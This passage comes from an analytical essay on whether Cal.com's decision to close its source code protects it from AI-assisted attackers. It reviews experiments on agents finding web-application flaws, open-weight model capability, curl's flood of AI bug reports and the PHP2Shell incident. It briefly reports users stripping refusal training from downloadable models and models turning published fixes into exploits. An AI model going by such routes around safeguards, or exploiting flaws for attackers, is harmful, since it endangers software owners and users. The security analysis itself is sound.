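| All six | 11.1% | 18.1% |

Every agent did better with the code, and overall they succeeded about 1.6 times as often. Only the weakest, MiniMax M2.5, improved fivefold, from 2 flaws to 10. Together the agents found 41 different flaws without the code and 58 with it. They found 63 in total, 22 of them only with the code and 5 only without it.

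Access to the source code helped less than one might expect because reading it was often not the hard part. In the largest group of failures, about 35%, the agent never worked out who should be denied access to what. The code shows which checks a program makes, but noticing a missing check may require some understanding of the application.

*MobileCybench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller effect in 13 Android applications. Five agents attacked each app, first with only the compiled version, scrambled to make it harder to read, and then with the source code as well. They broke at least one security rule in 28.8% of cases without the source code and 32.8% with it. The two agents that used Claude models did not improve, but they also refused to continue in many runs. The number of distinct flaws rose from 12 to 17, or about 40%, almost exactly the increase Yang and colleagues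 found.

Zhang and colleagues also tested attackers who had an ordinary account on the application's server and no access to the victim's phone, which is closer to an attack on Cal.com. Even without the source code, all five agents succeeded against the same two of 12 applications, but most of the servers withstood the attacks.

*Mythos for Offensive Security* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that agents in XBOW's tests performed worse without access to the live site than without the source code. XBOW sells tests of live sites, so it has a commercial interest in this finding. The comparison also has little bearing on Cal.com's decision, because an attacker can reach the live site whether or not the code is public. The more relevant result is that agents performed best when they had both the live site and the source code.

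Ziegler's other comparison supports Pumfleet's argument. Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Claude Opus 4.6 when neither model had the source code, and 55% fewer when both had it. The stronger model thus made better use of the code, and the advantage of having it may grow as models improve. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, however, GPT-5.4 gained much more from the code than the stronger Opus 4.8 did. The researchers also tried to test GPT-6 Astra on ten of the hardest flaws, but OpenAI's safeguards blocked every attempt.

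### When one flaw is enough

These figures help test the argument that an attacker needs only one flaw. Suppose an application has 15 flaws, the median in Hex Security's scans, and an agent is as likely to find each one as the average agent in Yang and colleagues' experiment. If the finds are independent, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)^15, where *p* is the chance of finding any particular flaw. This is 95% with the source code and 83% without it. With only three flaws, the chances are 45% and 30%.

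The calculation is crude, and a determined attacker would try more than once. But it suggests that hiding the code helps least when a product has many flaws, which is when its owner has most reason to worry, and helps more once most of them are fixed. Attackers need only one flaw, which makes them dangerous but doesn't mean that closing the code will stop them.

Cal.com might be able to notice an attacker's thousands of strange requests and block the sender, but the experiments didn't test this because the agents attacked isolated installations that nobody was monitoring. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, acknowledges in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that its own simulated networks also have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. Closing the code may therefore protect Cal.com more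 than these experiments suggest if it watches its servers closely. Without that monitoring, an attacker can probe the live service almost as freely as a private copy.

### How long old copies stay useful

Much of Cal.com's old code is still public in Cal.diy, and removing it from there would not have made it secret. *Open by Default After AI* (Kimmich and John, 2026) reports the British government's view that code developed in the open has already been copied and indexed elsewhere.

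An old copy is useful for as long as the servers run the same code, which can be a long time. The OpenBSD bug survived 27 years, and CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* describes a Firefox flaw that lasted 20. Most companies rewrite the parts that need new features and leave the rest alone. An attacker can take their time searching those old parts, trying again with each new model, and then test a promising flaw on the live service with a few requests. This removes much of the benefit of making attackers experiment where the company can see them.

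Rewriting the code makes an old copy lose its value much faster. Serious flaws in a web application are often in authentication and data handling, the parts that Pumfleet said Cal.com had rewritten. If the rewrites were as thorough as he suggested, the public code was already a poor guide to those parts in April. Only Cal.com can measure how much of the old code its servers still run, and Pumfleet gave no figure. The new code will have flaws too, but attackers will have to look for them without the source code.

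Old code may also help attackers who never open it, because AI models are trained on public code and discussion of it. Yang and colleagues tested this on 20 of the flaws in their study by telling the agents which software they were attacking. The success rate rose from 21% to 41%, a larger increase than access to the source code had produced across the whole set. In about a quarter of these attempts, the agents referred to known vulnerabilities or suspected weaknesses of the product. Some of the improvement probably came from training data about flaws that were already public, which would not help anyone find a new one. Sometimes an agent that was given the name pursued old flaws unrelated to the target. But Cal.com cannot hide its name, and models trained on its five years of public code may already contain much information about how the product works.

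The best evidence for hiding later code changes concerns security fixes. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page of findings from a research group that tracks AI progress, describes a test with Firefox, whose developers publish fixes before users receive the update. GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned such fixes into working exploits for six releases at about $1,000 each.

A hosted service can avoid most of this danger without closing its code by updating its own servers before it publishes the fix, though that does not protect customers who host the software themselves. Cal.com's commercial product also still shares code with Cal.diy, so when Cal.diy's maintainers publish a fix for that shared code, they show attackers where to look in the commercial product. To prevent that, Cal.com has to fix its own version first, which means keeping track of a repository that its engineers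 no longer work on.

### When attackers get stronger models

Pumfleet expected a downloadable equivalent of Mythos Preview before long. The developer of such a model cannot monitor its use or cut off a criminal's access, and users can remove much of its training to refuse harmful requests. An attacker can run the model on private hardware to search a public repository for flaws without the software's owner knowing.

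AISI estimated in July 2026 that the best downloadable models were four to seven months behind the leading closed ones in cybersecurity, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The downloadable model GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out four months earlier. GLM-5.2 got as far as the older Opus 4.5 in a simulated attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. CAISI, the US government's counterpart to AISI, also rated GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6 in cybersecurity.

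The downloadable models were also cheaper. A long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over $1 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model did not get as far.

In October, Epoch AI estimated the lag at six to seven months, with GLM-5.3 as the best downloadable model. If the two estimates hold, a downloadable equivalent of Mythos Preview, which was announced in April, would appear between August and November 2026. AISI warned against this kind of extrapolation because Mythos Preview was an unusually large advance and other developers may take longer to repeat it.

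Kimmich and John conclude from the short lag that a decision to close code because of one powerful model will soon be out of date. But as such models spread, a company also has more reason to keep its code private, because many more people will be able to search public code for flaws. The value of closing code depends on whether the new models gain more from reading code or from probing live services.

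GLM-5.3's early results suggest that AI models may get good at reading code before they get good at developing exploits. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, and beat both Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It trailed both on a test of developing exploits. CyberGym gives a model the source code and a description of the flaw, so GLM-5.3 did best at a task that an attacker cannot attempt on a closed repository.

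## Does public code get its flaws fixed sooner?

Hiding source code slows an attacker's AI agent, though probably by much less than Cal.com suggested. It also stops outsiders from reading the code and reporting flaws. How much a company loses as a result depends on who was finding its flaws before, which varies a lot among the projects that responded to Cal.com in April.

### Own scans and outside reports

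A company can scan its own code, as Discourse did to find its 50 flaws, whether or not anyone else can read it. Some of the work on the Linux kernel could also be done on closed code. It's FOSS mentions that Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the kernel's stable releases, has been running what looks like AI-assisted fuzzing, which feeds a program malformed input until something breaks.

A company that closes its code loses reports from outsiders who read it. Vikunja, an open source to-do application, has the clearest figures on such reports. Its maintainer answered Cal.com on 16 April with a post explaining why the project was staying open. According to Vikunja (2026), its last five releases had fixed 35 CVEs in about six weeks, more than one per working day. The maintainer had been getting detailed reports from researchers who had probably used AI to speed up their work and had then investigated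 properly. Several had reported more than one flaw.

The post does not say how many of the 35 came from outside, or how many of the researchers had read the code rather than only testing a running copy. Public code also helps those who only test, because they can install Vikunja on their own machines and attack it there without needing permission or touching anyone's data. Researchers have to test a closed hosted service on the company's servers, and may break the law if the company has not agreed.

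One of the 35 flaws was that Vikunja did not cancel a password reset link after use, so anyone who got hold of an old link could use it again. The maintainer argues that nobody outside could have caught this if the code had been closed. That seems too strong, because anyone with an account could have tried a used link a second time, and professional testers routinely check for this. An outside researcher did help by reporting the flaw, but by then it had been in the public code for about four and a half years, since a release in September 2021.

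Cal.com also got outside help from Strix, which reported flaws to it. But neither company said what share of Cal.com's known flaws outsiders reported, so it is hard to tell whether Cal.com was more like Discourse or Vikunja.

### How long flaws sit in public code

It's FOSS argued that fewer people look at closed code. It wrote that outside researchers found Heartbleed and Log4Shell, two famous flaws in open-source software, "precisely because the code was auditable". Heartbleed, in the encryption library OpenSSL, let attackers read pieces of a server's memory. Log4Shell, in the logging library Log4j, let attackers run their own code on the server.

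Outsiders found both flaws, but it took them years. OpenSSL released the faulty version in March 2012, and the public learned of Heartbleed in April 2014. The Log4j flaw entered the code in 2013, and a security team at the Chinese company Alibaba reported it in November 2021. Both libraries ran on a huge number of servers, so many people had a reason to read them. Heartbleed could also be found without reading the code. Two teams discovered it independently, and one of them, at the Finnish company Codenomicon, came across it while improving a tool that tests software from outside.

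The record of curl, the data transfer tool, is more useful than two famous cases because the project dates every flaw. *more views on curl vulnerabilities* (2025) puts the median age of a flaw when reported at about six or seven years, and the average at about eight. In June 2026 the project announced its oldest flaw so far, according to *[Daniel's week] June 26, 2026* (2026). It had been in public code since March 2001. The 20 longest-lived flaws in curl were all more than 20 years old when someone found them.

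These ages rule out the idea that public code gets its flaws fixed quickly just because people can read it. But they are less damaging to open source than they look, partly because a new tool that clears an old backlog finds many very old flaws, which raises the average age even as the software gets safer. We also can't tell from the ages alone whether open or closed code does better, because companies rarely publish a CVE for a flaw they fixed on their own servers, so we don't have figures for how long flaws last in comparable closed services.

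### curl's reports, from worthless to overwhelming

Curl is an unusually good example of how AI has affected the help a project gets from outsiders, because its founder, Daniel Stenberg, publishes nearly everything about the security reports it receives. For years curl paid a bounty for reports of vulnerabilities. Stenberg told The Stack that it had led to about 87 confirmed vulnerabilities for a little over $100,000, or roughly $1,150 each. In 2025 the money also attracted what maintainers call "AI slop", reports of nonexistent flaws written by language models. The team closed the bounty on 1 February 2026.

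In March the project went back to taking reports through HackerOne, and the reports were suddenly good. "The slop situation is not a problem anymore," Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos*. Almost every report now involved AI, and about 15 or 16% turned out to be real vulnerabilities, according to a summary of Stenberg's post. The improvement seems to come more from better models than from ending the reward, which might have driven away people who were only after money, because Kroah-Hartman saw the same change at about the same time across open source projects. "Something happened a month ago, and the world switched," he told Vaughan-Nichols, in a conversation that the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) quoted on 3 April.

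Then the volume of reports became the problem. By late May curl was getting more than one a day, four to five times the rate of 2024, according to a post by Stenberg that Willison excerpted. On one public holiday, a Thursday in May, 18 reports arrived within 24 hours. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] May 18, 2026*, noted that two years earlier this would have been two months' worth. In the spring he had thought curl might publish close to 50 CVEs in 2026, which would already have been a record. The release of 14 October alone fixed 22 vulnerabilities, almost as many as the 24 in all of 2016, the project's busiest year up to mid-2025.

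If about 15% of reports are real, somebody has to read six or seven of them to find one vulnerability. Scans by the AI companies have not made this easier:

- In May, a scan with Mythos Preview reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The curl team accepted one of them, Stenberg wrote in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026).
- In June, an engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits, who was working with OpenAI, handed over 22 issues after a week with the code. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*, counted one confirmed vulnerability among them so far.
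- In November, Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that checks important open source projects, sent 45 reports in a single delivery. The team confirmed five and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs at all, and one recommended a change that would have created the very flaw it warned about.

Anthropic's 45 reports came with demonstrations that made the program misbehave, much like the failing tests Discourse requires from its AI agent. A demonstration proves that something goes wrong, but a person still has to decide whether it could hurt anyone, and the models are weak at judging that. This judgment may be easier in a web application such as Discourse, where a test can check whether a user saw something private. The developers of a library like curl often cannot know how people use it, because it runs inside many other programs.

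The curl figures also support Pumfleet's complaint that no scanner can show a company that its software is secure. A month after the Mythos scan, the curl team had 18 confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for the next release, at most one of which came from that scan. Developers had been improving this code for decades and had rewritten each line more than four times on average.

Public code has thus brought curl a lot of outside help, probably more than the team can use. Stenberg said in a talk at the FOSDEM conference in early 2026, covered by LWN, that open source maintainers are usually overworked and underfunded. The team refused all vulnerability reports in July to get some rest. Since 26 October it has asked people to post low- and medium-severity flaws publicly, before a fix exists, in the hope that more volunteers will help with them. The maintainers accept that this gives attackers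 slightly more time to exploit those flaws. They keep serious flaws private and can still fix them fairly quickly. On 15 September an Anthropic researcher reported one that might have let a malicious server run code on a user's machine. The team confirmed it within hours, brought the next release forward by two weeks and shipped the fix on 14 October, 29 days after the report.

### A race between attackers and defenders

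A simple model can show how these effects trade off. Suppose a product has one undiscovered flaw, and attackers and defenders both look for it at random. Working alone, attackers would find it *a* times a year on average, and defenders *d* times. The chance that attackers find it first is then *a*/(*a* + *d*). If *a* = 1 and *d* = 4, attackers find it first 20% of the time.

The rates below are invented for illustration, but the last two rows use one number from the experiment by Yang and colleagues, which found that AI agents without the source code succeeded about 0.61 times as often as agents with it.

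| Situation | Attackers' rate | Defenders' rate | Attackers come first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open code | 1 | 4 | 20% |
| Closed: attackers at one fifth, defenders at half | 0.2 | 2 | 9% |
| Closed: attackers at one fifth, defenders at one tenth | 0.2 | 0.4 | 33% |
| Closed: attackers at 0.61, defenders unchanged | 0.61 | 4 | 13% |
| Closed: attackers at 0.61, defenders at half | 0.61 | 2 | 23% |

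In this model, closing the code helps if it slows attackers by a larger factor than it slows defenders. If Cal.com's "5-10x" were right, closure would help almost any company with its own security team. Even at the lower figure of five, a company would be worse off only if its defence lost more than four fifths of its speed, which could only happen if outsiders had been finding nearly all the flaws. With the measured 0.61, closure starts to hurt once the defence loses more than 39% of its speed. A company that finds most of its flaws itself, as Discourse may do, could therefore gain a little by closing its code, while Vikunja would probably end up worse off.

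The case for open code depends on friendly outsiders giving up, or at least putting in much less effort, when they can't read the code. They can still test a closed product from outside. If they kept looking as hard as before, closing the code would slow them and attackers by the same factor and wouldn't slow the company's own staff, so it would never hurt. But many probably would give up or do less. Some read the code because they host the software themselves or want to improve it, and others won't test a company's live servers without permission, which criminals are willing to do.

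The model leaves out what happens after a flaw is found. A defender still has to repair it, and even curl's urgent fix took four weeks. People who host the software themselves then have to install the fix, and Vikunja's users had five releases to install in about six weeks. Customers of a hosted service avoid the installation delay, which is one reason Cal.com was in a better position than a project whose users mostly self-host.

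The formula also covers only one flaw and assumes that both sides start searching on the same day and search at a constant speed. A company that scans every change before releasing it gets a head start, whether its code is open or closed, provided that it does not publish its changes before scanning them.

### Who pays for the search

*Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (Breunig, 2026), published on the day of Cal.com's announcement, described security as a contest in spending. In AISI's tests, Mythos Preview did better as testers paid for more tokens, the small units of text by which AI companies charge. If that continues without limit, a defender has to spend more on finding flaws than attackers will spend on exploiting them. It may not, because a stable program has a finite number of flaws, and a defender who keeps fixing them should eventually have few left to find. New features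 add more flaws, though, and better models find some that older ones missed.

Willison concluded that this favours open source, because all the users of an open library can share the cost of securing it. Say that 100 companies need the same piece of code and a thorough scan costs $2,000, about what Saffron estimated for Discourse at retail prices. If each company writes its own private version, scanning every version once costs $200,000 in total. If they share an open library, they can split the cost of one scan and pay $20 each, or spend the same $200,000 on 100 scans.

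This is a good reason to build on open libraries, but a much weaker reason for Cal.com to publish its application. Cal.com benefits from everyone else's scans of the open libraries it uses, even if its own code is closed. Few companies would pay to scan a scheduling product they rent from Cal.com, although some that host it themselves might. Discourse's experience fits this, since thousands of communities use its software but its own staff ran the scans.

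Even for a library as widely used as curl, companies help find flaws far more readily than they help fix them. Anthropic and OpenAI supported scans of curl, but Stenberg's team had to read the results. When the team stopped taking vulnerability reports in July, it kept supporting customers with a paid contract. Companies worried about curl's security could have bought one, but none did.

Avery Pennarun of Tailscale thought AI could take over some of this work. In the Vancouver conversation with Pumfleet that apenwarr transcribed, he said that AI is at least as good at reviewing code as at writing it. He suggested that projects could have a model check each proposed change and send flawed ones back for correction, so that maintainers would see only the good ones. He conceded that maintainers mostly haven't had time to set this up. He was talking about contributed code, where the question is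 often whether a change works. Curl's experience suggests that the hard part of handling vulnerability reports is deciding which ones matter.

The two men also disagreed about Mythos Preview. Pennarun was less worried about such models than Pumfleet because Anthropic had let defenders use this one first. If criminals had got it first, he said, they would have attacked important software before anyone could fix it. He called the early access "a gift", even if Anthropic also had marketing reasons for holding the model back. A little later Pumfleet pointed out that he had not been given this access.

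Pumfleet's complaint was fair in May, since a medium-sized scheduling company was not an obvious candidate for early access. But it's an odd reason to close the code, because a company that does so can lose the help that AI companies offer to open source projects. Access also wouldn't have given Cal.com the certainty Pumfleet wanted. After the curl team got the results of a Mythos scan, other people kept finding flaws in the same code.

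### The PHP emergency of October 2026

PHP is an open source programming language that runs on the servers of about 70% of websites. In October 2026 its developers rushed to fix two critical flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that allowed an attacker to run code on a server without logging in. Security researchers had found the flaws in audits using OpenAI and Google models, The Next Web reported in *PHP rushes out emergency patches*. Outsiders had used AI to examine public code and told its maintainers what they found, much as Saffron and Vikunja's maintainer would have hoped.

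Attackers also acted early, trying to exploit the flaws before PHP released its fixes on 21 October. Amazon, which runs decoy servers to record attacks, later found an attempt dated 17 October, according to a statement collected by Tsai (2026) in *PHP2Shell*. Several security companies also saw attempts before the fixes came out, as Arghire (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors*. Word of the flaws had leaked by then, so the attackers may have learned of them that way, or they may have found them in the code themselves. The public accounts don't show which happened. The difference matters because a leak can expose a flaw in closed software too.

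Tsai's collection includes a rumour that the flaws dated back to PHP 5, first released in 2004. If so, they had remained in one of the world's most widely used programs for many years, possibly two decades.

Open code helped somewhat during the wait. A developer named Vincent Schmalbach published two temporary settings to lower the risk after checking them against PHP's source code. A PHP core developer warned that only the update would really help.

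PHP's developers had to release the fix for four versions of the language, and then the people who run websites had to install it. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes operators spending the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the update and how to tell that it had arrived. Some operators put their sites into maintenance mode until they had patched them. Kerner's *PHP2Shell explained* (2026) describes the patching as a worldwide effort.

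It seems to have worked fairly well. By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported no wave of successful attacks on real sites. The same day, *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported another serious flaw, for which PHP did not plan an emergency release.

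The owners of many at-risk websites keep their own code private, but they had to install the update as quickly as everyone else.

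## Was security the real reason?

In his announcement, Pumfleet gave security as the "one simple reason" for closing Cal.com's code. Many readers didn't believe him. Some thought the security argument was merely convenient and others accused the company of inventing an excuse, but hardly any had evidence from inside Cal.com. It is publicly known that outsiders had found serious flaws in the product three months earlier. Cal.com's prices, the features it kept for itself and the licence it chose for the rest are also public, and they give some idea of its interests.

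### What Discourse and the press wrote

In the post promising that Discourse would stay open, Saffron wrote that he did not think Cal.com was acting in bad faith, but he called the security argument "a convenient frame for decisions that are actually about something else". Both statements can be true if people sincerely come to believe the reason that suits them best.

Saffron thought the main pressure was competition. Rivals can study an open product's design, and a well-funded one may copy the repository and sell a hosted version at half the price. He also mentioned how exhausting it is to deal with a community that objects to decisions, and investors who ask why the company gives away what they have just funded. He gave these as reasons companies in general close their code, and cited no evidence of which applied to Cal.com. His guess is informed, since he founded a similar company and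 probably knows these pressures well. But he had too little evidence to conclude so firmly that these are "business decisions, not security decisions".

It's FOSS was more tentative. After listing the features missing from Cal.diy, Sourav Rudra wondered "whether AI was the catalyst or the perfect scapegoat", then told readers not to mind him because he liked "yapping like this" now and again.

FOSS Force accepted Cal.com's stated reason. The writer expected readers to assume that this was another company complaining that open source doesn't pay, and answered, "Refreshingly, that's not the case." The writer was still hostile to the decision, predicting that hiding the code would fail and comparing Cal.diy to "crippleware", software with its useful parts removed. The subheading suggests that Cal.com published Cal.diy to keep its credibility, but the writer did not allege a hidden motive for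 closing the main product.

### Suspicions on Hacker News

The announcement also started a long argument on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. Most commenters there use pseudonyms, and their comments about Cal.com's motives were opinion.

Many suspected too few people were paying. One wrote that the company was "likely having a hard time converting people to paid plans". Another thought AI had made it easier to self-host software reliably, so fewer customers needed to pay a company to run it. Others suggested that users could now have an AI agent switch on or rebuild the paid features on top of the open core, without buying a licence.

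A related suspicion was that Cal.com feared being copied. One commenter guessed that the company wanted to stop people from using AI to "copyright-wash" its product, or rewrite the code until the original licence no longer applied. Others pointed out that closing the repository does nothing to prevent a "clean-room" copy, which is made by studying how a product behaves without looking at its code. One person claimed that anybody could rebuild Cal.com in a few evenings by pointing an AI agent at its website, and another challenged them to do it.

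The question of copying came up again in May, at a press conference in Vancouver that apenwarr transcribed. A journalist asked the panel what still protects companies from competition. Mike Conover, who runs the AI research company Brightwave, cited Cal.com as a product that is hard to reproduce. He said he would not know how to describe many of its makers' decisions to an AI model. Conover may have been partly polite, since Pumfleet was on the same panel. But if he is right, fear of AI-made copies was a weaker reason to close the code than the commenters assumed.

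One Hacker News commenter believed that "too many decent clones based off their code" were taking Cal.com's customers, but did not name any clones. Several commenters blamed investors, though nobody in the thread claimed to know that Cal.com's investors had asked it to close the code. A start-up adviser wrote that founders often publish their code to win early users, and later find that this makes it harder to raise money or sell the company.

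Another commenter found the timing suspicious. Fear of AI attacks had grown mainly since Mythos Preview appeared, which seemed too recent to have made a company change its core principles. The commenter added, "I might be very wrong here".

Some people defended the company. One argued that a commercial service faces massive liability if attackers get in, and cannot risk breaches now for the sake of better software later. Another said the decision was understandable even if the real reason was money, because AI was making open projects more expensive to maintain.

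In a blog post on 16 April, *Cal.com Went Closed Source and Nobody Bought the Excuse*, Sharma (2026) wrote that Cal.com's real problem was its failure to turn enough free users into paying ones. The post gives no figures for users, customers or revenue. Its title also exaggerates, since FOSS Force and some Hacker News commenters accepted the security explanation.

### The flaws of January 2026

Cal.com had good reason to worry about security well before Mythos Preview. On 13 January 2026 the public catalogue of vulnerabilities added an entry for a flaw in Cal.com that gave attackers full access to any user's account. OSV's *CVE-2026-23478* (2026) gives it a severity score of 10.0, the highest possible. The flaw was present from version 3.1.6 until the fix in 6.0.7, and the entry lists more than 400 affected versions.

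HEAL Security's *Critical Cal.com Vulnerability Let Attackers Bypass Authentication and Hijack any User Account* credits the discovery to the researcher jaydns, who reported it through Veri-Labs. Cal.com fixed its hosted service immediately, but people who hosted the software themselves had to install the new version. The maintainers reported no sign of attacks. According to the vulnerability database GCVE (2026), the US cybersecurity agency CISA also recorded no exploitation the day after the entry appeared, but judged that attackers could automate it.

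A second group of flaws became public about two weeks later. Underhill (2026), in *Cal.com Access Control Flaws Expose Millions of Bookings*, reported Gecko Security's findings. A faulty check in the sign-up process for organizations let an attacker take over existing accounts, including those of administrators. Missing permission checks elsewhere let any logged-in user read or delete other people's bookings across the platform and see attendees' names and email addresses. Gecko's researchers showed that the attacks worked, but there was no public evidence that criminals had used them, and Cal.com had fixed the flaws by the time the article appeared.

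Gecko's findings were separate from CVE-2026-23478, although both allowed an attacker to take over any account and both became public in January. CVE-2026-23478 concerned how Cal.com kept track of users who had already logged in, while Gecko's takeover flaw was in the sign-up process. Different people got credit for them, and Underhill advised updating to version 6.0.8, one release after the fix for CVE-2026-23478.

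AhnLab's *Cal.com Security Update Advisory (CVE-2025-66489)* describes another way to bypass the login check in version 5.9.7 and earlier. Strix had also reported flaws to Cal.com in the weeks before the announcement.

Pumfleet's fear is believable because Cal.com had repeatedly learned of ways into its customers' accounts, which was reason enough for alarm. Gecko's discovery also fits his claim about AI, since Underhill describes the research as AI-assisted. But the published reports don't show whether Gecko or jaydns relied on the source code, so we can't tell from them whether a private repository would have kept the flaws hidden.

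Pumfleet mentioned none of this in his announcement. His example was a bug in another project's operating system, although he had more relevant ones from his own product. The omission is not very suspicious, because few companies would remind customers of such flaws while asking for their trust. But it is also compatible with a less flattering security motive. One Hacker News commenter thought Cal.com lacked confidence in its code and wanted to conceal vulnerabilities. A company with closed code and a hosted service can often fix a flaw without telling anyone, which protects its reputation whether or not it makes customers safer.

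Sharma drew the opposite lesson from Gecko's report. An AI security firm had found flaws in public code that the community had missed, so Sharma argued that the sensible response was to fix the code and leave it open. Sharma also wrote that the fixes made after Gecko's findings are now closed. This seems wrong, because Cal.com released them in January, when it still published its code.

### The guest post from Hex Security

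Sharma also wrote that Cal.com's blog published a guest post by Huzaifa Ahmad of Hex Security on 13 April, one day before the announcement. The post is undated, so the claim depends on Sharma, who was writing only three days later and had little reason to get the date wrong.

If the date is right, Cal.com published the post a day before the announcement and almost certainly knew by then what it would announce. It could hardly have removed its commercial features from a large codebase and found maintainers for Cal.diy overnight. Cal.com probably also made the decision before Mythos Preview was announced on 7 April. That would answer the commenter who thought Cal.com had reacted too quickly to Mythos, and it fits the statement in ZDNET's article that the move was not about that model.

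Hex Security had something to gain from the argument. *Hex Security*, a profile by the start-up investor Y Combinator, describes AI agents that test customers' software around the clock instead of once a year. More companies will want this service if they fear attackers with AI. But Hex had less obvious reason to want Cal.com's code closed, because it could sell tests to both open-source and closed-source companies. Ahmad wrote that "the takeaway isn't about choosing open or closed source". If Cal.com meant the post to prepare readers for its announcement, the post was an odd choice, because a reader convinced by Ahmad would buy continuous testing and might leave the repository public.

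At the press conference that apenwarr transcribed, Pumfleet later said that Hex Security had told Cal.com that open source was five to ten times easier to hack. He said that if closing the code could make Cal.com that much harder to attack, he felt he had to do it to protect customers. His account makes it more likely that he believed the security argument. It also suggests that he believed it partly because of an inaccurate figure, since Ahmad's own published comparison showed a much smaller difference.

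### Did Cal.com need the money?

None of the critics had figures for Cal.com's revenue or for the share of its users who pay. One Hacker News commenter called the company unhealthy and linked to a business data site, but quoted nothing from it. Another wrote that Cal.com had raised around $32 million in venture capital. Investors who put in that much will expect a large return, but the total doesn't show whether the company was short of money in April.

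Pumfleet came closest to discussing Cal.com's finances in his stage conversation with Pennarun. According to apenwarr's transcript, he said Cal.com would never fire anybody because of AI and had never hired too many people to begin with. This is slight evidence against a financial crisis, though a chief executive would be unlikely to announce one at a conference.

The price list gives more reason to suspect that the free edition was reducing Cal.com's sales. Sharma puts the standard plan at $12 per user per month, or $864 a year for a team of six. Mann's notes list $15 for teams, and the difference may be a discount for paying yearly. The bigger obstacle was the 30-user minimum for businesses that self-host on a paid licence. At Mann's prices, that minimum comes to $5,400 a year for the teams plan and $13,320 for the organizations plan, so a firm with ten employees had a strong reason to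 make do with the free edition.

Sacra, which researches private companies for investors, makes a similar argument about much bigger users. Its *Cal.com adopts restrictive licensing model* points out that marketplaces and telehealth services can build the software into their own products and handle large numbers of bookings without paying. Cal.com loses far more potential income from one of these businesses than from a hobbyist who runs a copy at home.

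Closing the code could also lose Cal.com money. Sacra's *Cal.com alienating its developer community* describes how open source had brought in customers cheaply. Developers found the code, tried it, and recommended Cal.com at work when their employer needed support or features such as single sign-on or routing. Sacra expects this source of sales to weaken now that outside contributions no longer directly improve the commercial product.

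Some customers left or said they would. A Hacker News commenter whose two companies paid for Cal.com wrote that they had chosen it only because it was open, and that both would cancel. Another asked why anyone would now choose it over Calendly, which is also closed and more widely used. People who comment on such threads care more about open source than most customers do, so Cal.com may have lost very few. But a company that thought only about revenue would have had to weigh this risk, and nobody outside Cal.com knows whether the decision gained or lost revenue overall.

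Commenters also mentioned coss.com, a site Cal.com had launched the year before, which they saw as a strong public commitment to open source. One called the site a half-hearted change of business plan by a company that wasn't making enough money. Whatever its purpose, the site is hard to reconcile with another commenter's theory that Cal.com had probably wanted to close its code for years, because a company with that plan would have been foolish to advertise its commitment to open source a few months before carrying it out. Something seems to have changed after the launch, possibly the security situation, the company's finances or both.

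### What Cal.com hid and what it gave away

Cal.diy, the public version of Cal.com's code, lacks the features that businesses pay for, so the split between public and private code closely matches Cal.com's price list. If Cal.com had worried only about attackers, it would probably have hidden the code where a flaw could do the most damage. That would include the code that creates bookings and handles attendees' details, but Cal.com left a version of it public.

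Security could justify some of the removals. Features for teams need complicated rules about who may see and change what, and the account takeover flaw that Gecko found was in the sign-up process for organizations. Pumfleet also said that Cal.com had rewritten the most sensitive parts of its production code, so the public version may reveal less than it seems to. But Cal.com also removed its charts of booking statistics, whose code would be of little use to attackers, so the simplest explanation is that it withheld the features it sells.

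Cal.diy's documentation also directs commercial users to the paid product. This helps sales, but the warning against running a business on Cal.diy is reasonable because former interns maintain it.

The choice of licence is harder to explain by greed. Pumfleet had once dropped the MIT licence to protect the product from big technology companies, but in April he put the public edition back under it. A rival can now build Cal.com's basic scheduling engine into a closed product and keep its own improvements private. A company mainly afraid of rival hosts would be unlikely to allow this. One Hacker News commenter suggested more cynically that the AGPL had always been a quiet way to keep competitors out, and that Cal.com no longer needed it. That makes some sense if the company thought the remaining code had little commercial value.

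Cal.com's decision to hide all its new code also fits a fear of attackers better than a fear of rival hosts. As FOSS Force noted, companies that abandon open source usually adopt a licence that still lets people read the code but forbids them to redistribute it. Such a licence can stop a rival from selling a hosted copy, but it is useless against criminals, who will read the code and ignore the terms. If rival hosts had been Cal.com's main problem, it could have adopted a licence of this kind and caused less anger.

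It also fits one commercial worry, that only a licence had kept people from using the published enterprise code without paying. Several commenters believed that AI agents make it easy to adapt or rewrite such features. If they are right, a licence gives little protection and a private repository gives much more. The evidence therefore counts against the theory about rival hosts more than against business motives in general.

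Cal.com's rewrites of its production code look like a response to a security problem if they began after the January flaws. If they began a year or two earlier, the company was already moving away from open development before it gave AI scanners as its reason. Pumfleet gave no dates for the rewrites, though those dates would probably be the best evidence of motive the company could publish.

### The founders' replies

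In the Hacker News thread, a commenter asked when people had decided that security through obscurity was the right model. Peer Richelsen, the other co-founder, replied that his neighbour's 16-year-old son needed only 15 minutes and $100 in credits for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to hack an open source project. His reply included no demonstration and did not address the suspicions about money.

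Several critics asked why Cal.com didn't spend the $100 itself. Simon Willison asked whether the company worried that its message amounted to "We are no longer confident in our own ability to secure your data." Another commenter thought that was exactly the message of the company's video.

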